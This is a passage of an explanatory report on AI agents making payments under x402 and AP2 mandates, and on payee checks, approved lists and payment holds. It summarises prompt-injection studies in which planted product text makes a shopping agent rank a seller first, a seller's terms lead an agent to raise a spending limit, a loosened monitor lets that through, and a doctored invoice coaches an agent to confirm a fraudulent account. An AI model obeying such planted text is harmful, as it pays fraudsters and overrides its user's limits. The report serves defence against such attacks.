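You et al. ran 300 randomly generated payment orders against local copies of the contracts now in use. None of their attacks on x402's standard payment changed the payee, raised the amount or got a payment through after its deadline. But in all 300 cases, someone other than the intended intermediary could submit the payment, and it could also pass as payment for a different order at the same price.

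An outsider can't steal the money this way because the payee is fixed. But they can delay the payment, typically by up to about five minutes, or cause the shop to end up with two orders but only one payment. Ordinary agent traffic makes the second problem more likely. In a sample of payments on the Base blockchain, 40% overlapped in time with another payment with the same payer, payee and amount. A shop that checks only payee and amount can't tell such payments apart.

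Replacing the random one-time number with a hash of the order fixed this in every trial, at no extra processing cost. Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. It usually takes an extra contract that receives the money and forwards it to the shop, which adds about 25% to the processing cost. The MetaMask wallet's approval screen then showed this contract's address instead of the shop's, so users could no longer see whom they were paying.

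None of these changes puts the user's wider limits into the payment. Those limits have to come from the wallet's balance, a policy the wallet provider enforces, or a smart account (a wallet whose program can refuse payments that break set rules). AP2 can also settle purchases through x402. You et al. recommend including the hash of the checkout mandate in the signed payment, so that the blockchain enforces the link between the two.

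### A mandate for running shoes

Suppose that on Monday a user tells an agent to buy "running shoes, size 42, under €120, by Friday". The agent finds three suitable models at two shops, all slightly too expensive, and drafts open mandates so it can buy a pair if the price falls. The user approves the mandates and goes to work.

AP2 has a fixed set of limits that software can check. Its *Payment Mandate* covers the amount, total budget, allowed payees, payment method, repeat use and payment date. The checkout mandate covers allowed shops and items, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

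| Instruction | What the mandate can contain | What a machine can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | A list of acceptable item numbers | The basket contains a listed item, though it may be no good for running |
| Size 42 | Only the item numbers for that size | The item number is on the list, though the shoes may not fit |
| Under €120 | A maximum of 11,999 cents, in euros | All of it |
| By Friday | A last date for payment | The payment date, but not the delivery date |
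| One pair (implied) | A quantity of one | The quantity in each order |
| A genuine shop (implied) | A list of allowed shops | The shop is on the list, though it may be dishonest |

Only the price is easy to translate, and a developer could still get it wrong. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, while a longer one uses 20000 for $200. A developer who followed the first example and entered a €120 limit as 120 would set it to €1.20, which would only block the purchase, but a checker that read 12000 as euros would let the agent spend €12,000. The limit also applies to the whole payment, so a €115 pair with €8 delivery would be rejected even if the user meant the limit to exclude delivery.

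The instruction "by Friday" loses the most meaning when it becomes a payment deadline. If the user needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, the agent could meet that deadline by ordering them on Friday evening for delivery the following week. AP2 allows developers to define new kinds of limit, so someone could add a delivery date. The shop's software could then compare the promised date with the user's deadline, but this wouldn't show whether the shoes actually arrived on time.

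A mandate can specify a size if each size has its own item number, as in AP2's example of a women's size 9 sneaker. But item numbers are often a shop's own stock codes, and the same code may mean a different product at another shop. AP2 lists acceptable items and allowed shops separately, so signing one mandate per shop is safest.

The credential provider checks the amount and the payee, but it can't read the items because it sees only a hash of the order. This protects the user's privacy, and it leaves the shop to check whether the basket matches the user's list. An honest shop will catch an agent's mistake this way, but a dishonest one can approve a basket that doesn't match, and the user will have to dispute the payment afterwards.

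The software that checks the list of shops also has a weakness. Jiang and colleagues found that AP2's Python code compares shops by ID only when both records have one. Otherwise it accepts a match on name and website, so a different business with the same name and website can pass. AP2's specification requires an ID, but its example of an allowed payee leaves it out. Payment firms that handle the transaction later may still notice the difference.

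A quantity of one also doesn't guarantee that the user gets only one pair. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. That rule works only if the agent obeys it, yet the same specification treats agents as potential attackers. A manipulated agent could use the mandate to buy a pair from each of the two shops. The credential provider can prevent this by recording which open mandates it has already honoured, but only if all the agent's purchases go through it.

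If a shop is unsure about the order, it can reject the mandate and bring the user back to approve the final basket. A careful shop might do this if the delivery date looked tight, but one eager to make the sale has little reason to.

### Valid signatures on bad purchases

Prompt injection can change what the agent puts into a mandate before anyone signs it. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested this in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) on a working shopping system built to an earlier version of AP2, with the user present. Its four agents handled shopping, the merchant's side, payment processing and the user's credentials. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and used invented data. In every trial, the request was for outdoor basketball shoes.

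In the first attack, a seller hid an instruction in a product description to rank that product first. The agent ranked it first in all 10 trials with the hidden instruction and in none of the 10 without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the result clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the second attack, a malicious user tried to get the system to reveal another customer's details. This succeeded in two of 10 trials and partly succeeded in three more. The mandates stayed cryptographically valid throughout both attacks.

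Ten trials are too few to measure a rate precisely. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate above about 70%, and two out of ten with anything from 3% to 56%. The study also recorded which product came first, not how many users bought it. Newer models may well resist this kind of planted text better, but they are still vulnerable to dishonest sellers. The recent models that Chen and colleagues tested agreed to pay twice for the same data about half the time.

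An attacker can also tamper with the limits. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed the current version of AP2 and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk. They found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight on it. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The seller claims in its terms that the purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and the agent drafts a mandate with that limit and no restriction on the payee. A second AI component is supposed to flag such changes, but a software update has loosened its instructions and it lets them through. The user sees the explanation but no warning, and approves the mandate. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

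### How much better mandates would help

These results support the main objection to signed mandates, that a valid signature proves the agent had authority but not that it chose well. Defenders of mandates have several replies.

One option is to require the user to approve the final order, as the system tested by Debi and colleagues does. An attentive user might notice the wrong brand. But the approval screen shows the basket the agent chose, not the better shoes it ranked lower, so users will often approve a bad choice that looks plausible.

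A narrower mandate works better in some cases. If the user has picked three shoe models and two trusted shops, planted text elsewhere on the web can't make the agent buy anything else. The worst the agent can do within the mandate is choose the least suitable pair or overpay, for instance by paying €118 at one shop for shoes the other sells for €95. That €23 loss is probably bearable. The protection largely disappears if the agent drew up the list after reading the planted text and the user approved it unread. Checking the list properly is most of the work of shopping for a first purchase, but for printer paper or a monthly supplier bill, the user can check the list once and reuse it for years.

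Another defense is to check the mandate against the user's own words before signing. Aviv and colleagues recommend that a fixed rule outside the model reject any limit above the user's, and that a seller's text never justify raising it. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and indicate when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. The rule would have blocked the $80 camera purchase, because a program can easily compare $80 with the user's $50 limit. But a manipulated agent can misreport that limit, so the user should enter it directly on the trusted surface.

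No such rule can decide which basketball shoes are best for outdoor use. Debi and colleagues suggest filtering product text for planted instructions before the agent reads it, and checking sensitive actions with software that the model can't influence. Filters will miss some attacks, and a seller can also mislead an agent with ordinary false advertising that contains no instructions.

Defenders of mandates can also point out that a person's signature doesn't prove the person chose well either. Banks still consider authentication worth having, even though it does little against APP fraud. Mandates are also worth having because they prevent tampering and overspending, even though they can't ensure that an agent chooses well. The objection is a reason to keep mandates narrow and to have the user set the limits before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote.

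In the invoice case, whether a mandate helps depends on when it is written. If the agent drafts the mandate after reading the doctored invoice, the mandate will name the fraudster's account and the £840 payment will pass every check. If the owner signed a standing mandate months earlier that listed the supplier's real account number, the same payment will fail. AP2 can't yet express that second mandate properly, because its payee record has an ID, a name and an optional website, but no field for a bank account number.

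## Do checks on new payees work for agents?

Even without a mandate, the firm's bank can see that the firm has never paid the account number on the doctored invoice. When a payee is new, a bank can compare the payee's name with the name on the account, set a lower limit or ask for extra proof on the first payment, or restrict payments to approved accounts. These controls can work whether a person or an agent orders the payment, but an agent may deal with far more new payees than a person does, and someone still has to act on the result.

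### How a name check works

The UK's name check is called Confirmation of Payee, and the EU's is called Verification of Payee. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank. That bank compares the name with its records and replies before the payer approves the payment. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers, and Eftsure's *5 years in* lists much the same four for the UK. The payer decides what to do with the answer.

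| Answer | What it means | What a person does next | A sensible rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Usually pays | Pay, if the name came from the user's own records |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, and the bank shows the registered name | Compares the two names | Pay only if the difference is on a fixed list of harmless ones |
| No match | The account is in another name, or the payer has the name badly wrong | Corrects the details, cancels or pays anyway | Stop and ask the user |
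| Verification not possible | The payee's bank can't check or didn't answer | Decides without the check | Stop and ask if the payee is new |

*Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026), a July proposal from the Payment Systems Regulator, sets out the UK rules and would keep them in force beyond 1 November. The rules require a check when a customer adds a payee or changes an existing payee's account details. They also cover details that someone else enters for the customer by a method the bank allows, which probably includes an agent using a firm's online banking. But they exempt payments to several accounts at once, and payments sent through a direct technical connection that skips the bank's usual steps. A firm that automates its payments may well use one of these exempt methods.

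The EU has a similar gap. Companies, unlike consumers, can opt out of the check when they submit payments together in a batch file. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) reports that in January 2026, its corporate customers opted out for 80% of their files of ordinary euro transfers and 67% of their files of instant transfers. A firm could therefore lose the check unintentionally if its bookkeeper entered payments one at a time and the agent that takes over submits them in a file.

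Software can also run the check separately from the payment. According to FF News' *NatWest and SurePay partner to launch Confirmation of Payee for HMRC*, NatWest set up such a service for the UK tax authority, which checks payees in bulk through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that such checks are moving into the treasury software that businesses pay from, and that the US Federal Reserve introduced its own name-check tool in January. An agent could call one of these services before it drafts a payment, but nobody appears to have published a test of how agents handle the answers.

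### Misdirected payments and fraud

The best-known result for the UK check is a 59% fall in claims for payments to the wrong account, measured as a share of payments sent. The figure comes from Pay.UK, which runs the UK's instant transfer system. These claims typically arise when someone mistypes a digit and pays a stranger. Fraud victims usually type the account number correctly, because the criminal supplied it, and banks handle their cases as fraud. The 59% figure therefore doesn't show whether the check reduced fraud.

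Agents will probably benefit less from this part of the check, because software that copies an account number from a record rarely gets a digit wrong. It is more likely to pick the wrong supplier when two have similar names. The name and number then both belong to the wrong supplier, so the check returns a match.

The best evidence on fraud is older and weaker. In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator compared banks that had introduced the check with banks that had not. It looked at scams that the check might prevent, such as invoice fraud and impersonation of a bank. These made up four of the eight types of APP fraud that UK banks record, and about half of the losses in 2021. At banks with the check, the value of these scams fell by 10% relative to the other banks in the year to the third quarter of 2021, and by 16% to 17% over the next two quarters.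 By the second quarter of 2022, the regulator could find no effect.

Even the early figures may be too favorable. Some fraudsters moved to accounts at banks without the check, which lowered the number of scams at banks with the check and raised it at the others without changing the total. Banks without the check handled less than 5% of instant transfers by value but received 15% to 20% of these scams. Fraudsters now have fewer such banks to move to, because more than 99% of the firms that send instant transfers in the UK offer the check. Pay.UK also reports that losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20% to 40% since the launch, but banks introduced many other controls in those years.

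Some sources quote much larger effects for the Netherlands. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee*, an article based on the views of the payments technology firm Tietoevry Banking, reports an 81% fall in fraud of all kinds. That would be surprising for a check that addresses only some kinds of fraud, and Tietoevry was urging banks to adopt the check.

### The first year in the EU

Banks across the euro area had to offer the check from 9 October 2025. Cazenave and Hollette's *Verification of Payee* reports that in France, 66% of checks in December and January returned a match, 13% a close match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. The corresponding figures in *Verification of Payee* (2025), from Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, are 60%, 19%, 14% and 7%. Most of the French checks were on single payments, many of them by consumers, so a firm with well-kept records might get more matches.

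Nearly all of the mismatches must be innocent. Austria's central bank found that about one payment in 16,000 was fraudulent in 2025 (OeNB, *115,4 Mio EUR Schaden durch Betrug im Zahlungsverkehr im Jahr 2025*, 2026). If French transfers had the same fraud rate and every fraud produced a no match, only about one no match in 3,000 would involve fraud. This estimate is rough because the Austrian figure includes card payments and new payees are riskier than old ones. A vendor claims, and the UK regulator repeats, that payments with mismatched names are 25 times more likely to be fraudulent, but the risk would still be small because so few payments are fraudulent to begin with.

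Checks limited to new and changed payees find more cases worth reviewing. Green and Abbott (2025), in *ScotPayments*, describe a service that has run 15,578 such checks for Scottish public bodies. About 10% returned no match in 2025, and the service considered that about 5% of all checks warranted a fraud investigation. Green and Abbott don't report how many turned out to be fraud. One organisation that checked all new details had no returned payments from August to December 2024.

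There is little evidence yet on whether the EU check reduces fraud. In a survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, half of the people who had noticed the check said such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers, but these could include typing errors as well as fraud. Fraud losses rose 17.6% in Austria in 2025, mainly because of bank transfers, and by more than a quarter in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). The check was in force for less than three months of 2025, so these figures can't show that it failed.

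### What to do with a close match

PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) lists punctuation, word order and legal forms such as GmbH among the differences that produce a close match. Banks share only a minimum set of matching rules, so, as Deutsche Bank notes, a company's result can depend on whether the payer writes "Ltd." or "Limited".

When the bank reports a close match and returns the registered name, an agent might put that name into the order and try again. The bank will then report a match, but only because it has compared its own record with itself. An agent trying to finish a task could easily do this, since correcting a name looks like fixing an error. Cazenave and Hollette point out that payers can use the returned name to correct their records. That makes sense once someone has established that the account belongs to the right company.

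The name the agent submits should come from the user's records or a contract, not from the invoice or the bank's reply. Fraudsters already try to supply both the name and the account number. In a comment published with Cazenave and Hollette's article, the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel describes fraudsters who suggest that the check works better for individuals and ask the victim to name the company's finance chief as the payee. An agent that took both details from such a message would get a match and pay the fraudster.

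Ordinary program code can handle the easy cases. It can ignore capitals, punctuation and standard abbreviations, and let the agent pay if the names then match exactly. It should treat "Harlow Print GmbH" and "Harlow Print AG" as different companies, and refer anything else to the user. A VAT or company registration number would be more reliable than a name. Cazenave and Hollette want banks to check those numbers instead, but this depends on banks making them available.

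Automated systems also tend to let payments through too readily when a check returns no result. When customers submit files to the payments firm Convera, payments go ahead automatically after a match, a close match or a "verification not possible", according to Convera's *Verification of Payee*. A fraudster can choose where to open an account, and the UK experience suggests that some will choose a bank that can't respond to these checks. If such cases are as rare as they were in France, stopping for them would delay few of an agent's payments.

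### Approved lists and changed account numbers

An approved list is stricter than a name check, because a fraudster who opens an account in a matching name can pass the name check but still isn't on the list. There is little evidence on how well lists work. In 2022, banks and others told the UK regulator that fraud was low on savings accounts that can send money only to one nominated account. They attributed this to the single destination and the separate checks that providers make on it. Savers usually nominate their own account, so this is weak evidence about a list of 40 suppliers.

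Like the exceptions to a spending cap, the list should identify payees by account number, and a changed number should count as a new payee. Three years of honest invoices are evidence only about whoever controls the old account, because anyone can write the supplier's name on an invoice. If the agent's software records payment history by name, the fraudster in the invoice case benefits from the supplier's good record. The UK rules avoid this by requiring a name check for changed details as well as for new payees.

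When an important supplier changes its account, someone should call the supplier on a number the firm already had, even if the name on the new account matches. A criminal can register a company with a similar name and open an account for it. The calls aren't much work. If each of 40 suppliers changes its account every five years, the firm makes about eight calls a year.

An approved payee list protects the firm only if the agent can't add to it. Otherwise, an attacker can plant instructions in an invoice for the agent to add a payee and then pay it. The agent can still collect the details, run the name check and propose an entry. A person should then approve the entry on a screen that shows the full account number and where it came from. In a larger firm, that person should not also approve the payments. A waiting period before the entry takes effect may also help if someone uses the time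 to check it.

Very small firms will find approving new payees irritating, because the owner is often the only person available to do it and wants the agent to take over such chores. But most of the work comes at the start. Once the owner has approved the regular suppliers, the agent can pay them for years, within its spending cap, without asking again.

### Two new payees a month, or 25

How much work it takes to check new payees depends on what the agent does. Suppose a bills agent pays 40 suppliers a month, two of them new, and a shopping agent buys from 30 shops a month, 25 of them new. If the user has to review every new payee and each review takes ten minutes, the bills agent's user spends 20 minutes a month on reviews and the shopping agent's user spends 250.

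| | Bills agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payees in a month | 40 | 30 |
| New payees to review | 2 | 25 |
| Share of payees reviewed | 5% | 83% |
| Time spent on reviews | 20 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The rule works well for the bills agent. That agent rarely pays anyone new, so a new payee is worth checking, and the user has time to check. The shopping agent routinely pays new shops, so a shop being new is almost no indication of risk. The user will probably start approving shops without reading the details, or turn the rule off.

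The user could instead review only the payees that fail the name check. At the French rates, the shopping agent would get about five "no match" and three "close match" results a month if it paid every new shop by bank transfer. Eight reviews are manageable, but the agent would pay the other 17 or so shops without review, and a match shows only that the account belongs to the business named. Name checks also don't help with most online shopping, because they apply to bank transfers and most shops take cards. A stablecoin address usually has no bank to confirm a name.

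A lower limit on first payments suits the shopping agent better. Suppose it can spend at most £50 at a new shop without asking. Most small purchases go through, and if all 25 new shops are fraudulent, the user loses at most £1,250 that month. An attacker could direct the agent to 100 fake shops, though, so the user also needs a cap on total spending at new shops, perhaps £300 a month. A lower first-payment limit helps the bills agent less, because an ordinary first bill may be £840 and would need a review anyway.

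The limit shouldn't rise just because the first payment went through. Otherwise a fraudster can send a £5 bill, wait for the agent to pay it, and then send one for £800 as a known payee. It would be safer to raise the limit only after the user confirms that the goods arrived. As with the limits that Brazil and India set for new devices, there is little evidence on how much fraud this prevents.

### Shops with a record elsewhere

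Most of the 25 shops are new only to this user. Thousands of other people may have bought from them, and a registry or reputation score could let the agent draw on their experience.

A registry lists businesses that someone has vetted. Card networks have long had something like this, because a business needs an account with a bank or payment firm before it can take cards. India applies the idea to agents by letting delegated devices pay only merchants. For other payment systems, a registry could link a company's registration number to its account number, and the agent's wallet could refuse any payee that wasn't listed. Vetting establishes that a business exists and who owns it, but the business can still deteriorate or change hands afterwards. If businesses pay for their listings, the registry's operator also has a reason to be lenient.

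A reputation score uses the payee's record with other customers. A bank or card network can see how long an account has been receiving money, how many unrelated people have paid it, and how many of them complained. A user's own history with a shop is usually too short to show much. After three payments without a problem, the shop's true fraud rate could still be above 50%, while after 300 payments with no fraud reports it is probably below 1%.

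These records have three weaknesses.

- Complaints come late. A shop that takes orders and delivers nothing may look perfect for two or three weeks, so recent payments shouldn't count until customers have had time to complain.
- Fraudsters can fake customers. A raw payment count means little on a rail where payments cost almost nothing, as the self-payments and bulk flows on x402 show.
- Honest new shops have no record. If every agent refuses to buy from them, they will never get one. Small first purchases are a reasonable compromise.

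The bank that holds the payee's account is another clue to fraud risk. In the UK in the first half of 2024, the fraud rate by value at smaller firms receiving payments was 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. An agent could use a lower limit for payments to accounts at the firms with the worst records. Blocking these payments entirely would be unfair to the firms' many honest customers, and fraudsters would move their accounts again.

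### Genuine payees who cheat

The UK regulator's definition of an authorised push payment (APP) scam, quoted in Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), covers payments to someone the payer didn't intend to pay and payments to the intended person for a purpose the payer didn't intend. Name checks help only with the first kind. If a seller takes an agent's payment into an account in the seller's own name and never sends the goods, the name matches because the agent paid the seller it meant to pay.

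This is a large gap. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods or services that never arrive, made up 73% of UK cases in the first half of 2024. Investment scams were 4% of cases but 25% of losses. Some of these criminals use accounts in other people's names, which a name check might catch, but many victims already know the account name because the criminal gave it to them.

A supplier that charges £940 for £600 of work is even harder to catch, because its account number is on the approved list, the name matches, the company is in the registry and its other customers are satisfied. To catch the overcharge, the firm has to compare the bill with what it ordered and received. Bookkeepers often skip that comparison for small bills, but an agent with access to the orders and delivery notes could do it for every bill.

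## Do delays and warnings help when no person is being rushed?

When a name check fails or an account number is new, the bank can warn the payer, hold the payment, or both. Banks use these controls largely because criminals rush people. For example, a caller posing as the bank's fraud team tells a customer to move their savings within ten minutes, when the customer might have seen through the story given an hour. An agent doesn't panic about a deadline, so a pause alone does little to change its decision. But a pause also gives other people time to notice the fraud, which can help whether a person or an agent ordered the payment.

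### Rules in the UK, Singapore and India

Since October 2024, the same month as the UK's refund rule for APP fraud, a UK bank has been able to hold an outgoing transfer for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. According to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, the bank must base its suspicion on facts. An unusual payment justifies questions but not necessarily a hold. The bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it. It can use the time to question the payer, contact the police or try to talk the payer out of the payment. It must not hold the payment longer than it needs to, and it must repay any interest or late fees the delay causes.

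In the invoice case, a bank could use this power if it suspected the fraudster. It probably couldn't if the agent paid an honest supplier twice or split an £1,800 bill to get under a limit, because only the payer's own software would be at fault. A firm that wants such payments held will have to arrange that itself.

According to RBI's summary of the rules, banks in Singapore must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important credentials or makes a first transfer to a new payee. During that time, they may block or limit outgoing payments. In 2025, the main banks also began holding online transfers for a day, or rejecting them, if they would quickly take more than half the money out of a large account.

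India considered delaying ordinary transfers too. In April 2026, RBI proposed a one-hour lag on transfers of ₹10,000 or more (a little over $100) by individuals and small unincorporated firms. Payments above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value. The bank would have debited the account provisionally, and the customer could have cancelled for any reason within the hour. The proposal exempted payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques. Customers could also exempt an urgent payment or a payee they trusted, though RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might talk victims into doing so.

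RBI seems to have dropped the mandatory one-hour delay, as Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported on 23 November. Draft rules published that day instead let any customer name a trusted person who must approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer. Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed the delay among RBI's ideas a week later, but it appears to repeat the April paper. Business Standard's editorial on the draft, *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), mentions the delay as an idea from the April paper but doesn't list it among the new measures. The new rules are due to take effect in July 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block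 Digital Banking Debits Instantly*.

Neither version would affect many agents. The devices that can already pay on UPI are allowed to pay only merchants, and the lag exempted payments to merchants. The trusted-person rule does not cover UPI.

### Thinking again, and being found out

A delay can prevent a loss in two ways, and RBI relied on both. The payer may reconsider once the criminal's pressure eases, or someone else, such as the bank, a relative or an earlier victim, may discover the fraud while the bank can still cancel the payment.

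The first mechanism fails if the pressure lasts longer than the delay. In India's "digital arrest" scams, criminals pose as police officers and may keep a victim on a video call for hours or days. An hour's wait gives such a victim little chance to think, because the criminal is still on the call. Business Standard reported over 21,900 complaints about these scams between January and August 2026, involving more than ₹647 crore, or about ₹295,000 per complaint. Banks told the FCA of a similar problem with victims who have come to trust the fraudster. If one bank refuses the payment, these victims may send it through another.

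The second mechanism doesn't depend on the payer's state of mind, but it works only if someone else learns of a problem in time. The receiving bank may be better placed to do so than the payer's bank. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes a plan to let banks immediately hold money linked to suspected fraud in the account that received it. The account holder would have 20 days to explain the transactions. Such a hold works equally well whether a person or an agent sent the money.

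### What the experiments tested

Most of the evidence concerns warnings. The most informative study, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), is an online experiment in which UK adults handled three payment requests in an imitation banking app: a builder's invoice for a kitchen, a laptop from an online seller, and an overdue tax bill. One of each participant's three requests was fraudulent and contained clues such as an odd sender address. Participants earned rewards for paying the genuine requests and avoiding the fraudulent one. Of the 15,888 people recruited, 8,958 completed all three tasks.

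The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the app. Some added text about the money the user could lose. Some added prominent buttons to cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank. Others asked about the payment first and showed warnings mainly when it looked risky. These five versions show the main results:

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Paid genuine requests |
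|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Added text about losses | 18% | 51% |
| Added buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings only on risky payments | 23% | 65% |
| Warnings only on risky payments, plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the biggest difference. With risk-based warnings and buttons together, the share who paid the fraudulent kitchen invoice fell from 16% to 3%. The text about losses had a small effect overall and none when the fraud came third in the sequence, though the buttons still worked at that point.

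The experiment shows that an obvious way out helps people who are already suspicious, but it doesn't show that delays help. Although one of the buttons postponed the payment, nobody had to wait, and the time people spent on each task did not differ significantly between versions. The experiment also didn't test whether people would have made the postponed payments the next day. Participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent, which probably explains why they refused so many genuine ones. In real life, where perhaps one payment in thousands is fraudulent, losing even a small share of the genuine ones would be a serious drawback of putting such screens on every payment.

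The largest test was on Alipay, the Chinese payment app run by Ant Group. For *Mental States* (2022), Wen, Xu and colleagues, some of whom worked for Ant Group, rewrote the warning the app shows when it suspects fraud. Over two months, 43,015 users saw one new warning, 153,470 saw another, and about four million saw the old one. Fraud followed 0.24% of the old warnings, 0.13% of the first new version and 0.17% of the second. The new versions' rates are 46% and 29% lower than the old warning's, smaller reductions than the 62% and 46% the paper states.

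The better warning said that the payment was probably a scam, that the scammer might be using a fake identity and that the user would struggle to get the money back. It also reduced the share of warnings after which a user went ahead with a safe payment, from 94.6% to 90.4%. Per 100,000 warnings, it prevented about 110 frauds and interrupted 4,200 safe payments, or about 38 for each fraud prevented. That is probably worthwhile for large transfers, especially since some of the interrupted users will have paid later, but probably not for a £5 purchase.

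General messages seem to do much less. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent clients over 40 a message about criminals who phone people and pretend to be the bank, the tax office or the police. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other clients, before and after the message and on either side of the age limit. It found no significant effect, even though phone scams made up about 60% of the fraud cases. The study could have missed a modest benefit because it included so few victims. The message also arrived in the online bank's inbox, perhaps months before the criminal called, whereas the Alipay warning appeared during the payment.

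Banks' own figures are harder to interpret. National Australia Bank's customers abandoned payments worth 48.5 million dollars in November and December 2024 after seeing real-time alerts, according to The Paypers' *NAB adopts scam warnings and drives USD 48 mln in abandoned payments*. Some of that money would have gone to criminals, but some customers will have dropped a genuine purchase, paid another way or changed their minds for unrelated reasons. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the total was fraud.

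None of these studies made anyone wait. There appears to be no published controlled trial of an imposed delay, whether an hour, 12 hours or four days. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci et al., 2024), a registered trial with a planned sample of 3,000 people, also compares messages rather than waiting times. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (Axiom Economics, 2025), a review for the UK payments regulator, recommends slowing risky payments to give people time to think, but notes that there is relatively little research on whether such measures work outside experiments.

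There is even less evidence on whether delays help others detect fraud. RBI justified its one-hour delay by citing a "golden hour" after a fraud, when banks can still stop the money from disappearing, but it gave no figures for how much the delay would save. The main argument for holds is that a bank can cancel a payment before sending it but often can't recover it afterwards. That is a good reason to hold payments, but it doesn't establish how long to hold them. A bank could test this by holding a random half of its moderately suspicious payments for an hour and the other half for a day, then comparing the losses.

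### Asking the same agent again

Before testing their warnings, Wen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had lost money to scams. About half had seen a warning when they paid, and two of them asked the scammer about it.

If a bank holds a suspicious payment and asks the agent to confirm it, the agent may reread the invoice, find the new bank details that an attacker planted there, and confirm. Waiting a day doesn't help if the agent then consults the same document. The attacker can also prepare for the question by adding a line to the invoice that says the bank may query the new account and that the firm has already approved it. Criminals who phone their victims coach them for the bank's questions in the same way.

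Repeating the question would help if the agent's errors were random. Suppose a model accepts 20% of doctored invoices. Only 4% would get past two independent readings, but if the same invoices deceive the model every time, 20% still get through. The real figure will be in between, probably closer to 20% when the planted text is effective. In the shopping test by Debi and colleagues, the agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten runs. Using a different company's model for the second reading should help somewhat, though it will still be reading text that the attacker wrote.

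A second check is more useful if the attacker's text can't reach it. The approved payee list is one example, because it stops a payment to an unlisted account whatever is written on the invoice. A language model could also check the payment if it received only the payee, amount, account number and payment history, not the invoice. It would have less information than the first model, which matters for a complicated bill, but the account number is enough here.

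Notifying the user is another way to get a real second opinion, if the user receives the notice. UK banks must notify the payer when they hold a payment, but the notice may well go to an inbox the agent reads. An agent told to handle routine correspondence could then answer the bank's questions itself. The bank should send the notice to a phone or app that the agent can't operate, and accept confirmation only from there. The trusted person in India's draft rules helps for a similar reason, since a criminal who has been working on the account holder probably hasn't spoken to the trusted person. The April version let customers change the trusted person only after a 24-hour wait. The same wait would stop a manipulated agent from replacing the firm's approver and paying immediately.

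A hold also gives new information time to arrive. Another victim may report the fraudster's account, or the real supplier may send its own invoice for the same £840, which software could match to the held payment. The agent can seek information itself, for instance by emailing the supplier at an address already in the firm's records, and the supplier may reply before the hold ends.

Warnings can also be adapted for agents. "Beware of fraud" is of little use to an agent, but a message that the payee's account is nine days old gives it a fact it didn't have. A fixed rule can act on that fact, for example by asking the user to review every large payment to an account less than a month old. The rule should be in program code, because text in the invoice can persuade a model that merely weighs the warning to ignore it.

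Software does have one advantage over people here. A program applies a rule about new accounts to the thousandth payment exactly as it did to the first, whereas people can forget a warning. Jensen and colleagues describe an older American study in which volunteers telephoned 895 past fraud victims and warned some of them about a specific scam. The warning seemed to lose some of its effect between two and four weeks later.

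Singapore's cooling-off period after account changes carries over well to agents because it relies on the owner detecting the change. Suppose a thief steals a firm's password and connects their own software to its bank account. The bank notifies the owner that a new device or program has access and limits payments for 12 hours. The thief's software can't shorten the wait, and the owner has a clear reason to act, since nobody at the firm connected anything. Such changes are rare, so the delay seldom inconveniences honest users. The delay won't help if the thief connects the software on a Friday night and nobody checks until Monday.

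### How long to hold a payment

How long a hold should last depends mainly on how quickly someone will review the payment. Suppose a firm has its agent's payments to new accounts held for a fixed time, and the owner reviews them once a day. A fraudulent payment can arrive at any hour, and the owner recognises 60% of the frauds they review. Each hour there is also a 1% chance that someone outside the firm raises the alarm, for instance because another victim reports the account. These figures are invented, but others would produce a similar pattern.

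For a hold of D hours, up to 24, the chance that the owner looks before the payment goes out is D/24, and the chance that the owner stops the fraud is 0.6 × D/24. The chance of an alarm from outside is 1 − 0.99^D. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops the payment is 1 − (1 − 0.6 × D/24) × 0.99^D.

| Length of hold | Owner stops it | Outside alarm stops it | At least one does |
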